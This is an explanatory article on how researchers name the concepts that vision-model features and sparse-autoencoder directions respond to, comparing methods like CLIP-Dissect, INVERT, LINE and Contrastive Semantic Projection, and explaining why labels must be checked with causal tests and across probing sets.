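# Evaluating Which Concepts Vision Models Use: Embedding-Based Labels and Causal Tests

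## What it means to ask which concepts a vision model uses

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns information about it, such as the name of the main object. In between, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers. No one decides in advance what these numbers mean, because the network learns to compute them during training. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, try to describe the numbers in words afterwards. They might find that one number is high whenever a photograph contains water, and another whenever it contains stripes. These descriptions matter because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. A boat classifier that depends on the shape of the hull and one that depends on the surrounding water may do equally well on ordinary photographs, but the second will fail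 on a boat on a trailer.

In most of this work, a concept is a property that a person can name, such as "water", "striped" or "dog". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept more broadly, as any distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not human language has a description for it. The difference matters in practice because a method that assigns words to parts of a network can find only the concepts it has words for, and the network may have learned others.

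### How an image becomes a vector

Many of the models that researchers study in this way are vision transformers, a design introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The model first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers, and a learned matrix maps these to a new list of fixed length (which also happens to be 768 in the smallest version of the model). The model then adds a second list, which encodes the patch's position, to the first, number by number. It also puts one extra list, the class token, at the front of the sequence. A stack of layers, 12 in the smallest version, updates all 197 lists. Each layer mixes information between the lists and then transforms each one separately. The final state of the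 class token serves as a summary of the whole image, and a small classifier turns it into scores for the possible answers.

A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input. A list of numbers is called a vector, and a vector of 768 numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 768 axes. Each photograph produces its own arrow, so studying what the network has learned partly means studying which arrows point the same way.

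Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations with one number per position. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) averages each channel's grid to get a single number per image.

### Units, directions and probing sets

A unit is any part of a network that gives one number per input. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count single neurons and single channels as units, and also directions in activation space. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If the layer's activations are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and the weights are w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, then the direction's value for an image is

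w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Researchers are interested in directions because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores a concept as a direction. If the hypothesis is right, w · h measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding w to the activations pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have also found representations that no single direction describes well.

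A feature is a unit or direction that someone treats as a candidate for representing a concept. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, for a structure whose activation both predicts the concept and has a causal role in the model's behaviour. In practice, researchers call something a feature well before they have checked its causal role, and the looser definition leaves that role to be tested.

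To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run a collection of images, called the probing set, through the network and record the feature's activation on each image. The resulting list is the feature's activation profile, which has 10,000 numbers if the set has 10,000 images. Unlike the vectors in the previous section, which list many units' activations on one image, a profile lists one unit's activations on many images. It can only show responses to what the images contain, so a feature whose activation rises when snow is present will look inactive on a probing set of summer photographs.

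### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Neurons often respond to more than one concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rule out a subtle property shared by cats and cars as the explanation, because the neuron responds separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and any one-word label for it is wrong for some of the images that activate it.

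The best-known explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked out in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A layer with m neurons can have at most m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with m. A network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap a little. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the overlapping ones look slightly active too. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, with most of them absent from most images, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

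Two neurons and five features are enough to show the geometry. The neurons are the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane, and the features are five arrows of length 1 spaced evenly around the origin, like the corners of a pentagon, with the first arrow along the horizontal axis. The horizontal neuron then has the value 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the remaining two. Many networks replace negative values with zero, so this neuron fires for three different features. It does this even when working properly, because most of the features lie along directions that do not match the axes.

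Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large models as an unproven hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can also form in networks that have enough neurons for every feature, so finding one does not prove that superposition caused it.

### How a sparse autoencoder tries to separate them

If features lie along directions that no single neuron matches, researchers need a way to find those directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that learns to take a layer's activations apart and put them back together. In its simplest form it consists of two equations, an encoder and a decoder:

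z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the vector of m activations from one layer, for one image or one patch. E is the encoder matrix, with n rows of m numbers each, and b is a list of n offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z holds n feature activations, one for each SAE feature. D is the decoder matrix, with n columns of m numbers each, c is a list of m offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The SAE learns E, D, b and c from a large number of activation vectors. (Some versions, such as the one that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use, subtract c from x before encoding.)

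The number n is much larger than m. Stevens and colleagues use 24,576 features for a vision transformer whose vectors have 768 numbers, 32 times as many. Written out column by column, the decoder gives

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c

so the SAE rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of fixed arrows d₁ to dₙ, each scaled by how active its feature is. The arrow dₖ is the decoder direction of feature k.

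Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty, λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ), where λ sets the penalty's weight. The distance term encourages accurate reconstruction, and the penalty encourages using only a few features at a time. SAE designers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking all the z values and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate.

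Ideally, cat faces and car fronts get separate decoder directions, even though both directions involve the same neuron. The training objective doesn't guarantee this. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that an SAE can have many features, nearly perpendicular decoder directions and few active features per input, and still produce features that mean nothing to a person. Even a good SAE doesn't name its features. Feature 6,909 is a row of E and a column of D, and someone has to find the word for it.

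### CLIP and cosine similarity

Finding words automatically requires a way to compare words with the contents of images. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) provides one. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length in a shared embedding space.

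Closeness in this space means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where m is now the length of the two vectors and ‖u‖ is the geometric length of the arrow u, the square root of u₁² + u₂² + … + uₘ². The value is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling either arrow leaves the result unchanged, since only the direction counts.

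In each training step, CLIP receives a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. N of these N² combinations are real pairs, and training raises their similarity and lowers that of the others. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives more than a billion false pairs per step. In effect, CLIP learns to pick the right caption for each image from all the captions in the batch, and the right image for each caption.

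The way CLIP is trained has two consequences for any labelling method that uses it. First, training pushes matching image-text pairs to score higher than the mismatched pairs they are compared with, but sets no target score. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore high or low only relative to other similarities. Image and text vectors can even settle in separate regions of the space, which researchers call the modality gap. Second, CLIP learns which texts go with which images, and a text need not name everything in its image. People who post a picture of a yacht at sea write about the yacht, so the direction for open water may end up close to the word "boat".

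### Three questions about one feature

Suppose an engineer builds a boat classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder. The encoder turns a photograph into a vector x in the shared space, and a final layer computes a boat score, w · x plus a constant. The engineer also trains an SAE on the encoder's vectors. SAE feature k is active on photographs of water, including the sea, lakes and swimming pools, but stays at zero for a boat on a trailer in a driveway. The word nearest to its decoder direction in the vocabulary, the list of candidate labels, is "boat". Almost every boat in the training photographs was afloat, so the final layer has learned to raise the boat score when the feature is active.

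One can ask three things about this feature, and each involves a different calculation.

- **What does it respond to?** The answer lies in its activation zₖ on different images, which the encoder row determines.
- **What words does it lie near?** The answer lies in the cosine similarity between its decoder direction dₖ and the text vectors of the words. No image enters into it.
- **Does the output depend on it?** Removing the feature takes zₖdₖ out of x, which lowers the boat score by zₖ(w · dₖ). The answer turns on the final layer's weights w as much as on the feature.

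Suppose the engineer then retrains only the final layer, on photographs in which boats are often on land and water often has no boat on it, until w · dₖ is zero. The score no longer depends on the feature, but the feature still fires on water and still lies nearest to "boat" because the encoder and the SAE have not changed.

| Final layer | Candidate label | Does the feature respond to it? | Is it the nearest word? | Does the boat score depend on the feature? |
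|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "water" | yes | no | yes |
| Original | "boat" | no | yes | yes |
| Retrained | "water" | yes | no | no |
| Retrained | "boat" | no | yes | no |

For any two questions, some row has a "yes" to the first and a "no" to the second. An engineer who reads only the nearest word will conclude that the original classifier has a working boat detector. One who looks only at which images activate the feature will see a water detector in both classifiers and may worry about both, although only the original has the problem.

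In language models, too, the text that activates a feature can differ from what the feature promotes in the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that activates on text about business and finance but promotes the idea of war. It takes both facts to suggest that the feature produces phrases like "trade war".

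### The causal chain, and which link each test examines

To say that a model uses a concept through a feature is to claim that a chain of causes runs through it:

**concept in the image → feature activation → model output**

Oikarinen and colleagues define the two links precisely by splitting the network at the feature's layer. The lower part computes the feature's activation from the image, and the upper part computes the output from that activation together with the activations of all the other units in the layer.

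Running a probing set through the network and looking at the images with the highest activations tests the link from image to activation by observation alone, so it can confuse properties that occur together. Boats in ordinary photographs usually appear with water, so the strongest images for the invented feature will contain many boats, horizons and open skies. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two SAE features can activate on nearly the same regions of nearly the same images and still represent different properties, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. Changing the image is a stronger test of the same link. If someone paints out the water but leaves the boat in place, and the activation drops to zero, then water was the cause, provided that the edit changed nothing else important.

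Comparing a decoder direction with word vectors yields a guess about what the feature responds to. The comparison tests neither link, so the guess needs to be checked separately.

Testing the link from activation to output requires intervening inside the model, either by ablation, which removes the feature's contribution, or by steering, which raises or lowers its activation. Stevens and colleagues argue that a correlation between activations and a concept does not show that the concept drives the model's behaviour. An intervention tests whether the feature affects the output, but it does not test the other link. If a prediction changes after an ablation, the feature matters, but as Gu and colleagues stress, the change does not identify the visual property that the feature carries.

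One can also edit the image and measure how the output changes. If the boat score falls when water is removed from the image, the classifier depends on water, but this test does not identify the internal feature responsible. If removing one internal feature leaves the score unchanged, the classifier may still use water, because later layers also take input from the other units, which may carry information about water.

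Evidence for the two links also has to come from the same kind of image. A polysemantic feature might fire on water in seaside photographs and on glass buildings in city photographs, but affect the boat score only in the city photographs. Separate tests would show that the feature responds to water and that it affects the boat score, even though the classifier doesn't use water through this feature.

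## Naming a feature by the images that activate it

A person who looks at enough photographs that activate the boat classifier's feature will notice that they all contain water. Naming features this way works for a few dozen features, but not for the tens of thousands in an SAE. An automatic method needs a description of each image's contents and a rule for matching those descriptions to a feature's activations. Early methods took the descriptions from human annotators, while later ones take them from CLIP or from models that write text and generate images.

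### Network Dissection and its annotated pixels

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) started from Broden, a dataset that merges several collections of annotated images. It covers 1,197 classes of colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes, and most annotations outline the exact pixels. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

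Network Dissection tests how well a channel of a convolutional network outlines each concept:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's grid of activations.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of all grid positions in the dataset exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the annotations and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the channel's mask.
4. Compare the channel's mask with the annotated mask of each concept.

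The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), with both counts added up over the images:

IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one mask)

If a channel's mask has 1,000 pixels, the mask for "water" has 4,000 and they share 500, the IoU is 500 / 4,500 = 0.11. Zhou and colleagues call a channel a detector if its best IoU exceeds 0.04, and name it after the concept with the highest score. Even a good match can have a low IoU because the 0.5% threshold limits the size of the channel's mask. If water filled 10% of all pixels, a mask covering 0.5% of all pixels could reach an IoU of at most 0.05, even if every pixel in it were water.

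The labels can only come from the Broden dataset. Zhou and colleagues point out that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept the dataset lacks, even if that concept is clear to a person. Adding a concept means paying people to outline it in many images.

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, a method that needs only labels for whole images. For each concept, INVERT pairs every image that contains the concept with every image that doesn't, and computes the share of pairs in which the image with the concept activates the unit more strongly. This share, called the AUC (area under the curve), is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.5 for a unit whose activation is unrelated to the concept. INVERT can also search for combinations of concepts joined with AND, OR and NOT, and it uses a standard statistical test to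 check whether a score could be due to chance.

Bykov and colleagues compared the two methods on output units, where the correct label is the name of the class. On three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, INVERT correctly named 73% to 87% of the units and Network Dissection 19% to 20%. Network Dissection is at a disadvantage here because it is built on maps, and a classifier's output unit gives only a single number. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs are maps, the methods were much closer, at 98.8% against 95.1% on one and 95.2% each on the other.

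### CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect does not require annotations. CLIP can estimate how well any word fits any image, so Oikarinen and Weng could choose the probing images and the vocabulary independently. Their usual vocabulary is the 20,000 most common English words. The network under study can be any vision model, because CLIP processes only the probing images. With N images and M words, the procedure has three steps.

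1. **Compare every image with every word.** CLIP encodes the images and the words, and the products of their vectors fill a matrix P with N rows and M columns. The entry in row i and column j is the similarity of image i and word j.
2. **Record the unit's activations.** Each probing image also goes through the network under study, which gives the unit's activation profile.
3. **Find the best-matching column.** A similarity function compares the profile with each word's column of P, and the word with the highest score becomes the label.

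The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on the similarity function. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the output units of ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, with the ImageNet class names as the vocabulary. Cosine similarity between the profile and the column gave the right class for 15.9% of the units, compared with 95.0% for their preferred function, soft-WPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information). They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit.

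Soft-WPMI first turns each row of P into probabilities. It multiplies the similarities by 10, exponentiates them and divides by their sum, so that the words' shares of an image add up to 1. Call the share of word t in image x p(t|x). Each image also gets a membership value mₖ(x), the assumed chance that it belongs among the examples of what unit k detects. This is 0.998 for the image with the highest activation, falls evenly to 0.97 for the 100th, and is 0 for all the others. The fit of word t to unit k is a product over all the probing images:

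Aₖ(t) = product over x of [1 + mₖ(x)(p(t|x) − 1)]

An image outside the top 100 has a factor of 1, so it doesn't affect the fit. For an image in the top 100, the factor is close to p(t|x), so the fit is high only if the word suits most of these images. The factor can't fall below 1 − mₖ(x), which is 0.002 for the top image and 0.03 for the 100th. One badly fitting image therefore doesn't rule a word out, and the images that activate the feature most strongly have the most influence.

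The score then compares this fit with the word's average fit over all n units in the layer:

scoreₖ(t) = log Aₖ(t) − λ log[(A₁(t) + A₂(t) + … + Aₙ(t)) / n]

Oikarinen and Weng set λ to 1. The second term penalises words that fit everything. "Photo" suits the top images of every unit in the layer, so its fit to unit k is about equal to its average fit, and the two logarithms nearly cancel. "Water" suits the top images of only a few units, so it scores high for those units. The penalty depends on how widely a word fits images, not on how often people use it.

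CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under 4 minutes, while Network Dissection took more than 4 hours on the same hardware. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) note in *CoSy*, a benchmark for neuron labels, that INVERT is also slower than CLIP-Dissect.

### A worked example with four images

Suppose a probing set has four images and the vocabulary has three words. The table gives a unit's activation on each image and invented CLIP similarities.

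| Image | Activation | "water" | "boat" | "photo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing boat | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Surfer | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Car | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Cat | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| *Mean of the top two* | | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.290 |
| *Mean of all four* | | 0.215 | 0.205 | 0.2875 |
| *Difference* | | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.0025 |

The unit activates clearly more strongly on the sailing boat and the surfer than on the car and the cat. Averaging each word's similarity over the first two images gives "photo" the highest score, though it describes all four images equally well. Subtracting each word's mean similarity over all four images removes this advantage, and "water" then scores highest.

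This simplifies the published score, which multiplies probabilities over 100 images and takes its penalty from the top images of the other units in the layer. Under both scores, a good label has to fit the unit's images better than it fits images in general.

### Descriptions that don't come from a fixed list

No scoring rule can pick a word that is missing from the vocabulary. MILAN avoids the problem by writing its own descriptions. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) took about 20,000 units from seven vision models and showed people the 15 images that activated each unit most, with the active regions highlighted. Three people described what the regions had in common. A captioning model learned to produce such descriptions, and a language model learned how likely people were to write each description for any unit at all.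 MILAN picks the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | images) − 0.2 log p(d)

MILAN's score has the same form as the CLIP-Dissect score. The penalty's weight is only 0.2 because a full penalty also removes common words such as "the" and makes the text ungrammatical. MILAN can find labels like "splashes of water", which has no clear equivalent in Network Dissection's vocabulary. It can make serious errors on unfamiliar material, and once described brass instruments as noodle dishes.

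*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer et al., 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, which replaces the specially trained captioner with general-purpose models. One model captions the images that most activate a unit, along with crops of them, and GPT-3.5 condenses the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then makes ten pictures for each candidate, and the method chooses a label largely by how strongly these pictures activate the unit. Crowdworkers picked Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best more than twice as often as the best earlier method's label.

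Describe-and-Dissect makes its proposals once. LINE, which Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) introduced in the paper of the same name, keeps revising them. It starts by measuring the unit's activation on 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The five best class names and five random ones go onto a scoreboard. LINE then repeats a loop ten times:

1. A language model (Llama 3.1 8B) reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept that might unite or improve on the best entries.
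2. An image generator makes five pictures of the proposed concept.
3. The unit's mean activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score, and the concept joins the scoreboard.

At the end, the language model generates one broader concept that covers the top three, and LINE scores it the same way. The concept with the highest score becomes the label. For one unit, the scoreboard began with "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop produced "weightlifting". The broader concept, "table-based exercise", scored lower.

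Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three older methods on 100 units from each of six networks: two vision transformers and four ResNets (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each trained once on ImageNet and once on the scene collection Places365). They used three measures. The first two come from CoSy and use newly generated pictures of each label. The first, AUC, measures how well the unit's activation separates these pictures from ordinary photographs. The second is the difference between the unit's mean activations on the two groups, in standard deviations. The third is the correlation, over real photographs, between the unit's activation and another image-text model's estimate of how well the label fits.

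| Method | AUC | Activation gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

LINE leads on all three, but the first two columns overstate its advantage. LINE picks labels whose generated images activate the unit, and CoSy scores labels in almost the same way, using the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. A software bug also affected Describe-and-Dissect on the two transformers.

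The correlations avoid the circularity, and LINE leads Describe-and-Dissect only slightly on them. They are also close to zero for every method, so even the best labels account for very little of how the units respond across ordinary photographs.

Much of LINE's advantage probably doesn't come from the new labels its language model proposes. The language model supplied the winning label for 25% of the units, and the rest kept an ImageNet class name. INVERT chose from the same class names, but its AUC was 0.13 lower. INVERT tests names on real photographs, while LINE uses generated ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues also removed the labelled object from some photographs to see whether the activation dropped, which is stronger evidence than any of these scores.

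LINE has trouble with polysemantic units. Once one meaning has the highest score, the language model tends to refine it and may never propose the others. LINE also needs an image generator that can draw the concept, which rules out many medical and satellite images.

### Using similar images that leave the feature inactive

If cats often sit in cartons, any of these methods may give the label "cat" to a feature that responds to cartons. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) address this by pairing each of a unit's top images with the image CLIP rates most similar among those that activate the unit less than its average. For example, a photograph of a cat in a carton might be paired with one of a cat on a sofa. The cat appears in both, so it can't explain the difference in activation.

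The contrastive images have two uses. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can look at both sets and propose labels for what only the activating images contain. The projection that gives the method its name then chooses among the candidate labels. Let u be the CLIP vector of a top image and v that of its contrastive partner, both of length 1. The method computes

u − γ(u · v)v

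where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared content to remove. It averages the results over all the pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the label whose text vector fits the average best.

Suppose "carton" and "cat" are directions at right angles, the top image is 0.6 carton and 0.8 cat, and its partner is pure cat. Before the subtraction, the top image is closer to "cat". The subtraction leaves 0.6 carton and no cat when γ = 1, and 0.6 carton and 0.4 cat when γ = 0.5, so the result is closer to "carton" in both cases.

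Bouanani and colleagues first tested the proposals on 200 SAE features from a CLIP model, with three labels per feature. The vision-language models produced an average of 529 different labels out of 600 when they saw both sets of images, and 390 when they saw only the activating images.

A second experiment covered 200 units from each of four sources: ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and two SAEs trained on CLIP activations. Each unit had 30 image pairs. The main measure was a unit's mean activation on generated pictures of its label, as a percentage of its highest activation on the probing set. The table averages the published results over the four sources. All the methods started with the class names from a larger version of ImageNet, and the last two columns add labels from a vision-language model.

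| Method | Class names only | With labels from activating images | With labels from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Semantic Projection (γ = 1) | 40.9 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1 | 40.2 | 40.1 |
| SemanticLens | 35.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 |

Contrastive Semantic Projection extends SemanticLens, which averages the top images' CLIP vectors without subtracting anything. The subtraction and the weighting by activation together add about 5 points. But giving CLIP-Dissect the extra candidate labels adds 4 points, more than the 2.4 points gained by replacing it with the new method. Most of the 4-point gain appears even when the vision-language model sees only activating images. Someone who already uses CLIP-Dissect may therefore benefit more from better candidate labels than from switching methods.

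The ranking is different for the correlation with real photographs. Linear Explanations, which fits its labels to a unit's whole range of activations, scored 27.6% with class names only, compared with 24.2% for Contrastive Semantic Projection.

The older methods labelled one SAE feature "spider" or "garden spider" because nearly all its top images showed a spider. Bouanani and colleagues' method chose "spider web", and one of the images that activated the feature most strongly showed a web with no spider. The subtraction can also remove too much. The contrastive images for an elephant feature showed other animals in the same habitat, so the method removed what elephants share with other animals and chose "elephant tree", a plant. Setting γ to 0.5 restored the label "African elephant".

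The same problem affected a test on photographs of skin lesions, where the CLIP embeddings of the activating and contrastive images were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.96. With γ = 1 and only the eight diagnostic names as labels, the method reached a correlation of 12.2%, well below CLIP-Dissect's 21.5%. It beat CLIP-Dissect, 25.3% to 22.9%, only with γ = 0.5 and labels from both sets of images. Because the test covered 64 units and the standard errors were above 2 points, that lead is weak evidence that the method is better.

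### Repeated labels and labels of the wrong breadth

A labelling method often gives many units the same name. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) ran CLIP-Dissect on a layer of 64 neurons in a network that distinguishes ten kinds of scene. CLIP-Dissect used a vocabulary of 20,000 words but gave the neurons only 22 distinct labels. Dalal and colleagues then searched the web for new images of each label and counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron. Only five distinct CLIP-Dissect labels were confirmed. GPT-4 had 14 confirmed labels, and a logic-based method that searches a hierarchy of about 2 million concepts had 19. Unlike CLIP-Dissect, both of these methods used human annotations of the objects in the probing images.

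Repeated labels aren't always mistakes. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found the label "green" 19 times in the first layer of a vision transformer, while labels in later layers usually appeared once or twice. Several early units may detect the same green, or they may respond to different shades or to green in different parts of the image, which a one-word label can't express. Comparing the units' activation profiles would help tell these cases apart, since units that detect the same thing should be active on the same images. Other labels in the study, such as "aaa" and "slashdot", are harder to defend.

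A label can also be too specific or too general. Oikarinen and Weng report that CLIP-Dissect labeled one early unit "zebra" when it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detects blue. CLIP scores the whole image, so the method has no information about which part activated the unit. Methods that generate their own text often produce labels that are too vague, such as MILAN's "similar color patterns" and Describe-and-Dissect's "various perched creatures". Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the latter to Describe-and-Dissect's use of cropped images.

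There may be no single correct breadth for a label, because a narrower label can be more accurate but cover fewer images. For one unit in ResNet-18, INVERT's best three-part label was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96, but it covered only 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required a label to cover at least 1%, they got a much wider category of public transport and motor vehicles, excluding cars, and the AUC fell to 0.82.

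Labels based on a unit's strongest images may also be poor descriptions of the images that activate it less strongly. Two evaluators judged CLIP-Dissect's labels for 500 random units against each unit's ten strongest images, and the average score was equivalent to a match for 65.5% of the units. When Oikarinen and Weng looked at images from the top 1% and 5% of activations, many were only slightly related to the label. Colour labels fit these images better than object labels did, partly because a probing set contains few images of any one object.

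### Dependence on the probing set

In the four-image example, "water" scored higher than "boat" only because the set included the surfer. If a second picture of a sailing boat, with the same similarities as the first, replaces the surfer, "boat" has a mean similarity of 0.30 on the top two images and 0.23 overall, a difference of 0.07. The difference for "water" is 0.0625, so the label changes to "boat" even though the unit is the same.

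Real probing sets have the same effect. CLIP-Dissect named 95.0% of ResNet-50's output units correctly when the probing images came from ImageNet, 70.5% when they came from Broden and 46.2% when they came from CIFAR-100, a set of small images. The method can sometimes name things that the probing set lacks. CIFAR-100 has no dogs, but CLIP-Dissect still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units, because some CIFAR-100 images are closer to a breed's name than others are.

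Nobody knows the correct name for a hidden unit in advance, but the names produced by two probing sets can be compared. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection twice on the same scene classifier, using two parts of Broden called ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons they labelled, 60 received very different names. One was "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal, and another was "tent" on ADE20k and "bus" on Pascal. Polysemantic neurons could explain some of these differences, but the name from one set usually scored below the 0.04 cutoff on the other, so the neurons didn't qualify as detectors of both concepts on either set. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the names differ because the two sets have different contents. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

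Rare concepts cause trouble even when the probing set is a fair sample. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a measured score can be from its true value. For the AUC of a single concept, the error stays below

√[ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)N)]

with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the number of probing images and ρ is the share that contain the concept. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.03 for a concept in half of the images. For a concept in one image out of 1,000 it is 0.43, which is almost the whole distance between chance and a perfect score. This is a worst case and typical errors are smaller, but a specific label such as a bird species may rest on just ten images.

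Yan and colleagues recommend reporting a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Their method draws many new probing sets at random from the original images, labels the unit on each, and uses the results to build a set of concepts that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The guarantee depends on the probing images being a random sample of the images one cares about. Resampling ADE20k can therefore show that "pool table" is an unstable label, but not that the same neuron would be called "horse" on Pascal.

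## Naming a feature by its direction in a shared image-text space

Changing the probing set can change a feature's label but not its direction. If that direction lies in a space that also contains word vectors, one can label the feature with the nearest word, without using images. The difficulty is getting the feature into such a space. CLIP's final image vectors are already in one, but features from other models and from CLIP's earlier layers must be translated first, and the translation can change what they appear to mean.

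### Translating another model's vectors into CLIP's space

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, start from a vision model that has no text encoder. Each image x gives two vectors, f(x) from this model and g(x) from CLIP's image encoder. Text-to-Concept looks for the matrix W and the offset b that minimise

(1/N) × sum over the N images of ‖W f(x) + b − g(x)‖²

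Fitting W and b is ordinary linear regression, with one regression for each number in CLIP's vector. It needs images but no labels, and Moayeri and colleagues used the ImageNet training set. After fitting, one can compare W f(x) + b with the text vector of any phrase, such as "red food". Adding a feature's direction d to the model's activations moves W f(x) + b by Wd, so Wd is the vector to compare with text vectors.

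The main test was zero-shot classification, which assigns each image to the class whose text vector is nearest. The translated models were trained only on ImageNet and were about a third of CLIP's size. Vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy on a task with 17 broad categories of ImageNet objects. Most of the models named colours better than CLIP did. They were barely better than chance at reading digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models never learned to tell digits apart because training on ImageNet hardly requires it. The map could also be the cause, because it was trained on the same photographs.

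Moayeri and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from vectors to text. An ImageNet classifier has one weight vector for each class. They translated these vectors into CLIP's space and used each one to guide the language model GPT-2 as it wrote a single word. Crowdworkers judged the word relevant to the class's images for 92% to 95% of the classes, depending on the classifier. This is a lenient standard, because a word can be relevant without naming the class, as "water" is for most pictures of boats.

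The map may change the meaning of what it translates. Moayeri and colleagues raise this concern and allow only a linear map with an offset, because a more flexible map could compute new concepts from the model's activations and make the model look more capable than it is. But a linear map can also add meaning. Suppose a model detects boats but has no information about water, and CLIP's space has one axis for boats and one for water. Among the training images, 90% of those with a boat show water, and 10% of those without a boat do. The best linear prediction of CLIP's water coordinate is then 0.9 for any image with a boat and 0.1 for any other. The boat direction translates to (1, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.78 with "boat" and 0.62 with "water". An image of a boat on a trailer therefore gets a water score of 0.9, even though the model can't detect water.

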